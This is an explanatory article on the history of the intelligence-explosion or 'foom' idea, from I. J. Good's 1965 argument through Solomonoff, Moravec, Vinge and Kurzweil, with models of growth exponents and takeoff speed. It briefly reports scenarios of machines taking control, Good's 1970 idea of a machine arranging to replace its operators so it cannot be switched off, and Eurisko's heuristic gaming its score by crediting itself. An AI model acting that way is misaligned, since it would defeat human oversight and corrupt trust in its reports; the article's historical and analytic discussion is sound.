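# "Going foom" and the intelligence explosion: the history of an idea and the dispute over it

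## What an intelligence explosion would be

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Since 2008, people have used the nickname "foom" for the most sudden version, in which a single system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months.

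No intelligence explosion has happened. For most of its history the idea was speculation about machines that did not exist, but it is now relevant to existing AI systems. These write most of the code inside the companies that build them, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) does not set one.

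### The loop

To build a better AI system, researchers think of a change, write the code, run an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next. If an AI system could do much of that work, its developer could run many copies at once and have the equivalent of a large research staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. These copies would then produce a better system, or one that does the same work more cheaply, and the developer would use it for the next round of research.

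The usual name for this loop is recursive self-improvement, though people define it differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term even when humans still do nearly all the work, and whether the gains explode, speed up progress by some fixed multiple or fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The essay adds that AI has not reached that stage and is not bound to. Ord's wider sense is more useful for following the dispute because it leaves open what the loop would do.

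In this loop, AI could write better programs, design better chips, or run the factories that make them, and each route has its own delay. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Most of the recent argument is about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code with little growth in hardware. The results of one round of software improvement can go into the next almost at once.

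### Four separate claims

People who say they do or don't expect an intelligence explosion may have any of four claims in mind: that the loop exists, that it accelerates, that it is sudden, and that it happens in one place. A person can accept some of these and reject others.

Both sides now agree that the loop exists. Naam, a futurist and novelist who is a sceptic, grants in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI already helps to improve AI. But he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Engineers have long used a similar loop in chip design, where each generation of computer chips runs the software that helps design the next.

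A feedback loop can exist without growth speeding up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), explain why with a toy economy in which 200 units of input yield 20 units of output. People put a tenth of the output, 2 units, back into inputs, which therefore grow by 1%. Once inputs have reached 400, another 1% takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to keep growth at 1%. Growth speeds up if output has more than doubled, and slows if it has less than doubled, even though the feedback continues.

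World population growth was a feedback loop that accelerated for a long time, because more people meant more farmers and more people who might think of better ways to farm. According to figures from Davidson and colleagues, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0. The next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

AI progress could become very fast without this continuing acceleration. If AI took over from human researchers and made progress ten times faster in a single, permanent step, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring what Ord calls a decade of human-only progress.

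Growth can accelerate without being sudden, as population growth did over many centuries. Suddenness depends on how much time the change takes. In AI, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is called "takeoff". A hard takeoff is too fast for people to respond to, while a soft takeoff takes years. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, puts the hard kind at minutes, days or months and the soft kind at years or decades.

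Neither kind of takeoff is tied to self-improvement. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, gives an example of each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with foom, now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce large enough leaps for a fast takeoff before any self-improvement begins. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a "slow" takeoff, by which he means continuous growth that eventually becomes extremely fast.

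The last of the four claims is about locality, or whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world or gains would spread across the economy. The LessWrong entry includes locality in its definition of a hard takeoff, which it describes as an abrupt and local jump. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, more usefully treats "local or global" and "fast or slow" as separate questions, since an entire economy could grow quickly together and a single project could pull ahead of its rivals over a decade.

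The best-known debate on the subject, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, was largely about this point. Both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky expected it to come suddenly from one self-improving system, while Hanson expected it to build up gradually in many places. The answer may depend on which feedback loop drives the explosion. Davidson and colleagues expect a software-driven explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the explosion also needed robots and chip factories, they expect it to spread power across a much broader industrial base.

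### The growth exponent

Of the four claims, acceleration is the one that mathematics can sharpen most. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and dA/dt for the speed at which it grows. A simple and common assumption is that this speed depends on some power of the capability already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. (It is not the same number as the returns to research effort, r, which economists estimate from historical data, although both have their threshold at 1.)

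To double, capability has to grow by an amount proportional to A at a speed proportional to A^p, so the time it needs is proportional to A^(1−p). Every doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 17.0 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 24.0 months | 12 months | 6.0 months |
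| Fourth doubling | 33.9 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 48.0 months | 12 months | 3.0 months |
| Capability after 36 months | 5 times the start | 8 times the start | 68 times the start |

At p = 1 every doubling takes 12 months. This is exponential growth, the growth of money at a fixed rate of compound interest.

At p = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 1.41 times as long as the last. The amount gained per month keeps rising, because A grows with the square of time, but it is a shrinking percentage of A.

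At p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. The doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time of 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. After 40 months, capability is roughly 1,800 times its starting value, and about a month later it becomes infinite in the model. Any p above 1 also produces infinite capability in a finite time.

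Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real capability to become infinite. The equation holds only over some range. Exponential growth usually turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears a limit, and faster growth can end in the same way. World population, for example, long followed a curve that, taken literally, ran to infinity, but Sandberg notes that it left that curve in the 1970s.

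A model that eventually breaks down may still be accurate for the growth that matters. In the p = 1.5 column, the gain is roughly twelvefold a year before the breakdown, and all further growth happens in that final year. Even if the equation stopped working a month early, the rise up to that point would be more than a thousandfold.

One reason to expect a breakdown is that the equation treats feedback as continuous, whereas each trip round a real loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that if it can't fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each trip. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while the loop was getting shorter, become a very fast exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and later level off. How far the loop would shorten is uncertain. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026),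 a research roadmap for self-improving AI, cautions that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation quicker.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a point at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite in finite time, like month 41 in the example. Futurists use the same word for a turning point in history caused by superhuman intelligence. Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity", among them accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events. Only one involved infinite progress, and he found few people, if any, who thought it plausible. Even so, the shared word led some readers to assume that the whole subject rested on a claim about infinity, and they dismissed it as unphysical.

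A singularity in the futurist's sense doesn't require one in the mathematical sense. If capability grew exponentially, doubling every month, it would increase about 4,000-fold in a year, which would probably be enough to count as a turning point. A mathematical singularity can also be harmless. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between failures, which goes to infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, even though its success rate only rises to 100%. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the futurist's singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism.

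### What sets the exponent

Better AI raises p by doing more and better research. Diminishing returns lower it, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further unit of effort yields a smaller gain. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work. A shortage of computing hardware for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months no matter how capable the researchers are could also slow the loop. Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, since the research workforce might grow faster than the problems get harder.

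Measuring p is hard, partly because its value depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard chess rating, which would make p zero. Ord points out that the same record is exponential, with p equal to 1, if one measures the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. His analysis partly avoids this problem, because switching between a scale and its logarithm does not change whether the growth heads for infinity, though it can change whether the growth counts as faster than exponential.

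Small errors in p also matter. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 11.6 months when p is 1.05 and 12.4 months when p is 0.95. Measurements of AI capability are far too rough to detect this difference of less than a month, but the model reaches infinity after about 29 years in the first case and never does in the second. The exponent also need not stay constant. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, returns observed over a limited period are evidence about an explosion but can neither confirm it nor rule it out. People still disagree about what sets p and whether anyone can know it in advance.

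## I. J. Good's argument of 1965 and what came before it

Good's argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper about the brain and contains no equations. He had been giving versions of it since 1958. Others had been predicting for much longer that machines would overtake humanity, but few of them described the loop of self-improvement.

### Predictions without the loop

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) starts its timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI with the English writer Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. Butler, though, described people improving the machines rather than machines improving themselves.

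The mathematician Alan Turing discussed the prospect in two radio talks. In *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people. Even if people kept control, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said they would "feel greatly humbled" as a species. He thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He also expected that programming a machine to think would be much like teaching, which would leave a human teacher to improve the machine.

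Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He predicted fast change, but he had in mind machines that learn and did not describe one that designs its successor.

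The word "singularity" entered the subject separately. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark anticipates the futurist's singularity, but it is a single sentence paraphrased from memory, and it neither mentions intelligent machines nor gives a mechanism.

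Von Neumann came much closer to the loop in lectures on automata, or self-operating machines, at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He proposed that below a critical size, automata can only build things simpler than themselves. Above that size, in words Muehlhauser quotes, the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". This describes a chain of ever better machines, but von Neumann modeled it on biology. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, says he was interested in how living things reproduce and grow more complex over time, and hoped to get automata that could solve real problems. The quoted passage is about complexity and doesn't include the idea that drives Good's loop, that a more intelligent machine is also a better designer.

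### Good's versions of 1958 and 1962

Irving John Good, who died in 2009 at 92, was a British mathematician and statistician. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes him in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* as Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, for much of the Second World War. Good helped to build and program some of the first electronic computers there, and talked with Turing about intelligent machines and automatic chess players.

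When Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, he cited three of his own earlier pieces. In the oldest, *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951), he guessed that a machine would go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior when it could do its own programming. His guess did not cover what would happen after that.

In a lecture at an IBM research laboratory on 17 December 1958, Good argued that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly occur". IBM printed the lecture the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Good predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of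 the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The lecture also contains an early argument about takeoff speed. Good thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He expected the change to be sudden, but he described many good machines rather than one system pulling away from the rest.

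His third piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), reaches the loop in stages. Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that an "explosive development in science" would "unquestionably" follow.

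A note to the chapter defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred in any science. This is a weaker claim than an intelligence explosion, because a single generation of machines much better than human scientists might be enough to produce such progress, even if they never designed anything better than themselves.

The idea of a self-improvement loop was in print six years before Good's 1965 paper. Barrat dates the idea to talks Good gave in 1962, about four years too late.

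### The paragraph of 1965

Those talks were nonetheless the direct source of the paper. Good spoke at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962, and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964, and it came out in the series *Advances in Computers* as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The argument runs as follows:

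1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good adds that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile.

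Good doesn't explain why the machine could design something better than itself, and not merely something better than people could design. A natural answer is that if people designed the first machine, it is their best work, and a better designer ought to be able to improve on it. This answer is less secure if people built the machine without really understanding it, a possibility Good allowed for. He supposed that money and complication could make up for a lack of ingenuity, so that a carelessly designed machine of 10 trillion components might do as well as a well-designed one of a billion. A carelessly designed machine would presumably leave a lot of room for better design, though its makers would know less about how to find it.

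Part of Good's conclusion is true by definition, because a machine that far surpasses every human being has already left human intelligence far behind, whether or not it ever builds a successor. The word "explosion" also implies that the growth continues, but none of the stated premises is about continued growth.

### The missing premises

To get from better machines to an explosion, the argument needs at least four more premises:

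- The step can be repeated, with each new machine designing a better one in its turn.
- Each gain is large enough to produce another gain of at least comparable size.
- The difficulty of the next improvement does not rise faster than the ability of the machine that is looking for it.
- Materials and time do not hold the process up.

Good knew that the step might not repeat for ever. In the 1962 chapter he considered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling, and suggested that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, much as businesses and countries can grow too large. He said this would explain why genius is close to madness and why people in general are not much more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations. For example, mad people and geniuses often had a bad childhood, and a much bigger head would make a person top-heavy. He concluded that it was "odds on",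 meaning more likely than not, that there was no ceiling, which is a weaker claim than the "unquestionably" of his 1965 paper.

Even if there is no limit to how many times machines can design better successors, the size of each improvement matters. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine has an ability of 100 on some scale and designs a successor with an ability of 110. The table shows the ability of later generations under three assumptions about the gains.

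| Generation | Each gain is half the last | All gains are equal | Each gain is 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 130 | 147.5 |
| 4 | 118.8 | 140 | 181.3 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 231.9 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 1,233 |

If each gain is half the one before, every machine still designs a better one, so all of Good's stated premises are true, but no machine ever reaches 120. From a starting level of 100, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their sum stays below 20 however many are added. Shortening the time between generations would only make the machines approach 120 sooner.

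Good came closest to an argument about the size of the gains when he replied to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. This fits his earlier guess that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than a baby. If he was right, the distance from ordinary human ability to far beyond it is short. However, he gave no evidence for the factor of two, and it covers only the step from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence, so doubling the budget again might bring a much smaller gain.

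One objection to Good's argument was in print before his 1965 paper. In a note at the end of Good's 1962 chapter, an associate editor of the book wrote that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the point also applies to designing better machines, where it becomes the problem of diminishing returns.

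Good says almost nothing about time and materials in his paragraph, though his own plans for the machine suggest that they would matter. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a human being would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he expected people to educate the first machine much as they educate a child. If its successors also needed new equipment and an upbringing, each generation would take time, and he did not estimate how much. If the first generation in the right-hand column of the table takes one year, the second two years and the third four, the gains of 10, 15 and 22.5 work out at 10, 7.5 and 5.6 units a year. Progress then slows down even though the gain grows with each generation. In 1962 Good had at least specified that the new machine should be more economical than the old one, but he left this out in 1965.

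Good also addressed the possibility that the machine might refuse to design a better one. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment.

Good's conclusion may still be true, since the missing premises may all hold. But his stated premises are equally consistent with both columns, so they do not justify his word "unquestionably". Much of the later dispute is about the premises he left out.

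### The rest of the paper

Most of Good's paper covers subjects other than the intelligence explosion. Its longest section, about 20 pages, sets out a theory of how the brain stores and recalls ideas. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a vast artificial neural network, and he hoped the theory would help explain how such a machine would behave.

Good started from a proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb that each element of conscious thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that stays active together for about half a second. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more densely connected groups that remain active after the assembly has broken up, typically for about ten seconds. Subassemblies and sensory input together determine which assembly becomes active next. Two ideas remind a person of each other because their assemblies share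 subassemblies.

One of Good's examples is a person reciting several hundred digits of pi. Because there are only ten digits, the current digit isn't enough to determine the next one. The last six digits are enough, provided no run of six occurs twice in the part the person has learned. For example, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 is followed by 5. In Good's theory, each digit leaves behind subassemblies that die out at different rates. The ones still active therefore record the preceding digits and their order, and together they trigger the next digit.

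He applied the same theory to meaning, arguing that a statement's meaning to a listener lies in the subassemblies it leaves behind, and that the purpose of meaning is to reduce the number of links the brain needs. If people could express every proposition in a hundred ways, a brain would need 10,000 links to connect all the wordings of two associated propositions, but only one to connect their meanings. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to handle meaning and use ordinary language well, and that it could learn to do so by reward and punishment, as a child does.

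Some of this now looks prescient. Barrat thinks Good was more right about neural networks than he knew. Other details were wrong, such as the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the artificial neurons. The argument for an explosion doesn't depend on any of these details, since Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would work on.

His remarks on cost are partly a joke. An economist had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at no less than £100,000 million. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, about £100 million, to build it. Until one was built, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together, and he thought their feats by about 1980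 would attract large grants for further development. Good treated this stage of partial automation mainly as a way to raise money, whereas much of the present argument is about the stage itself.

In the conclusions of his 1965 paper, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His earlier forecasts were bolder. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or from about 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. The century ended without such a machine, which shows that Good badly underestimated the difficulty of building one. This is a reason for caution about his confidence in the later steps, but it doesn't refute his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

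### From survival to extinction

The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good was hopeful about the outcome, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is somewhat circular, because people would need some control over the machine before they could rely on its advice about control.

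Barrat complains that writers who quote the famous paragraph often leave out the condition that the machine be docile. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the sentence with a full stop before the condition. Good himself was the first to omit it. In his conclusions, he repeats that the machine will be the last invention people need make, but he doesn't mention docility.

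Good returned to the problem in later statements, which Muehlhauser collects. In 1970 he rejected the idea that people could just switch off the power, because the machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", and he called for an association to study the subject. In 1982 he wondered whether anyone had to solve the problems of ethics before building an ethical machine. Philosophers were nowhere near solving them after 2,500 years, and he did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers.

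By 1998 Good was much gloomier. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and he wrote a biographical note in the third person that nobody read out at the ceremony. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In the part Barrat prints, Good recalls his opening sentence about the survival of man, says he wrote it during the Cold War, and writes that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He adds that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

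Good's wording suggests that he had changed his mind only about which outcome was likelier, though Pendleton remembered this as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion. Good "suspects" the worse outcome without declaring it certain, and he withdraws nothing about the explosion itself. He had already named extermination as a possible result in 1958. The reason he gave for the change was political. In 1962 he had imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to join together, which he called a possible route to world government.

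## From Good to "hard takeoff": the idea between 1980 and 2007

Good did not say how large each gain in machine intelligence would be, how long it would take, or what anyone could know about the world afterwards. Between 1980 and 2007, several writers gave conflicting answers to these questions. Early in that period, one researcher tried to build a small part of the self-improvement loop.

### Eurisko

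In the late 1970s and early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, a program that could modify its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. His earlier program, AM, had used a fixed set of heuristics to look for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics, and eventually found little that was new. Lenat concluded that a program needs new heuristics to explore new areas. He therefore stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same format as the ideas they worked on, so that one heuristic could alter another. He also gave each heuristic a score for its usefulness.

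Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat won the American championship in 1981 with a fleet the program helped design, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. He had guided the search and weeded out its poor results, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

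The program did much worse at improving itself. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reported that Eurisko had succeeded in several problem areas but that Lenat had not got it to devise good heuristics for itself, though he remained optimistic. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown had offered an explanation in 1983. In AM, short pieces of code happened to correspond to meaningful mathematical ideas, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics needed much longer code, which small changes mostly turned into nonsense. The scoring could also go wrong, as when one heuristic rose to the top by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another had found something valuable.

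Lenat moved on to Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, because he thought a program had to know far more before it could learn much by itself. Eurisko was one program running on the computers of its time, so it is weak evidence about what later machines could do. But it could rewrite its heuristics freely and rarely improved them, so access to its own workings was not enough to make it much better.

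### Solomonoff and the shrinking doublings

The simplest mathematical version of the loop starts from Moore's law, taken here to mean that computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose that AI programs running on these computers take over the research behind each doubling. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so they get through the same amount of research in one year, then in six months, then in three. The times have a finite sum:

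2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In the model, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The halving makes the growth exponent p equal to 2.

Ord credits this toy model to Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, though Solomonoff's version is more complicated. Yudkowsky gave the four-year version in 1996, in a message that Hanson (1996) quoted on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness. He also wanted a better argument that computer power would double every two *subjective* years, as experienced by the sped-up researchers.

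Hanson's second point concerns the main assumption, that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling took twice as much research as the last, the faster programs would still need two years for each one. Another assumption is that only research takes time. If each new generation of chips needed another six months in the factory, the doublings would take 2.5 years, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on. They would never take less than six months, so growth would level off at about fourfold a year. Finally, the series assumes that the hardware has no physical limit.

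Solomonoff's model includes people and money as well as machines. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. R is annual spending on AI computers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. Then:

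dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first equation describes machines joining the community as fast as money can buy them. In the second, the percentage growth of x is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant a at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that people alone would double x every four years. Once the machines equalled the people, c would be 2 and a doubling would take two years. Together the equations give:

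dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates and p is again 2, so c becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive level of spending. Solomonoff gives this time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (An exact solution makes each about a tenth of a year shorter.)

To estimate the date, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R 0.1, and the "infinity point" would come about 11 years later, around 2036. This depended on someone first finding a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take from one to 50 years.

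Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and acknowledged that expecting hardware to keep improving beyond the technologies already in sight was a matter of faith based on past performance. But he thought it "very likely" that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to relativity, cars, nuclear weapons, lasers and the other great advances of the past century all arriving in a single year. His equation supports the hundredfold estimate less than it seems to. With R = 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double and reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point, so the equation would have to hold almost until then.

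### Moravec's threshold

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for the weakest feedback that would still give an infinite result. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he began by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, that speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

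Moravec thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he weakened it so that speed grew only in proportion to knowledge, the infinity gave way to exponential growth. The infinity returned when he made speed proportional to the square of knowledge. He had expected no infinity in the intermediate cases.

He explored that region in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). A growth exponent just above 1 postpones the infinity without removing it. In his units, the infinity comes at time 1 for an exponent of 2, at time 10 for 1.1 and at time 100 for 1.01. He then tried growth proportional to x(1 + log x), which is faster than p = 1 but eventually slower than any p above 1. Growth was extremely rapid but did not reach infinity in finite time, although it did when he squared the logarithmic factor.

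Ord restates the threshold in terms of successive generations of machines. Suppose that each generation designs the next and that the first design takes a year. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the designs take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total time grows without limit. A thousand generations take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the times are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into less than 20 months. For the total to stay finite, speed has to grow only slightly faster than n. A speed-up of n × log n is still too slow, but n × (log n)² is enough.

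The machines therefore don't need to double in speed each time. But the calculation still assumes that every generation takes the same amount of design work. If the nth design needed n times as much work as the first, even machines n² times as fast would take 1/n of a year to complete it, and again speed would not become infinite in a finite time.

Readers raised this kind of objection at the time. In a discussion of Moravec's equations on the Extropians list in November 1999, the programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He cited diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. Another subscriber complained that such exercises were reinventing fifty years of economic research on growth.

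### Vinge and the failure of prediction

The word "singularity" in Moravec's titles came from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University. Vinge first used it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as beyond human understanding, like the centre of a black hole.

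Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) defined the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI from scratch.

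Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but said the forecast might fail if nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. Performance would then level off in the early 2000s, and although machines would be very powerful, nothing would "wake up".

Vinge also distinguished faster minds from better ones, which the equations of Solomonoff and Moravec do not. He called a human-level mind running at high speed only "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would reach any human insight. If greater speed can't substitute for a better mind, a model of faster or more numerous researchers could contain an infinity without including the change that mattered most to him.

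In a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list in September 1998, Vinge (1998) sorted the possibilities into no singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". He rated a very hard takeoff the most likely, but expected it to come from many small, widely distributed systems. The later definition of a hard takeoff as an abrupt and *local* jump would exclude the case he thought most likely. The second most likely outcome, in his view, was that people would never learn to manage the complexity of software, and so there would be no singularity.

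By then he was also making a milder claim, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is easier to defend than the claim that prediction would fail completely. If it did, there would be no reason to prefer one way of building a superhuman mind over another.

### Kurzweil's smooth curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word "singularity" famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but he meant something different by it. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that technology had been accelerating for a very long time and would continue to. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought the long-run data already showed doubly exponential growth.

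Under doubly exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For example, a technology might double once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. After those forty years it would be about 33,000 times better, and it would never become infinitely good. In the simple Moore's law loop, by contrast, a technology that took a decade to double the first time would become infinitely good after twenty years.

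Kurzweil's curve corresponds to growth proportional to A log A, which is almost the same as Moravec's intermediate case. It would arise if the amount of research grew in proportion to A, while each unit of research became more productive only in proportion to log A. Kurzweil made this argument in 2003, and Ord later arrived at it independently. Kurzweil preferred this curve partly because it avoids an infinity, and he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

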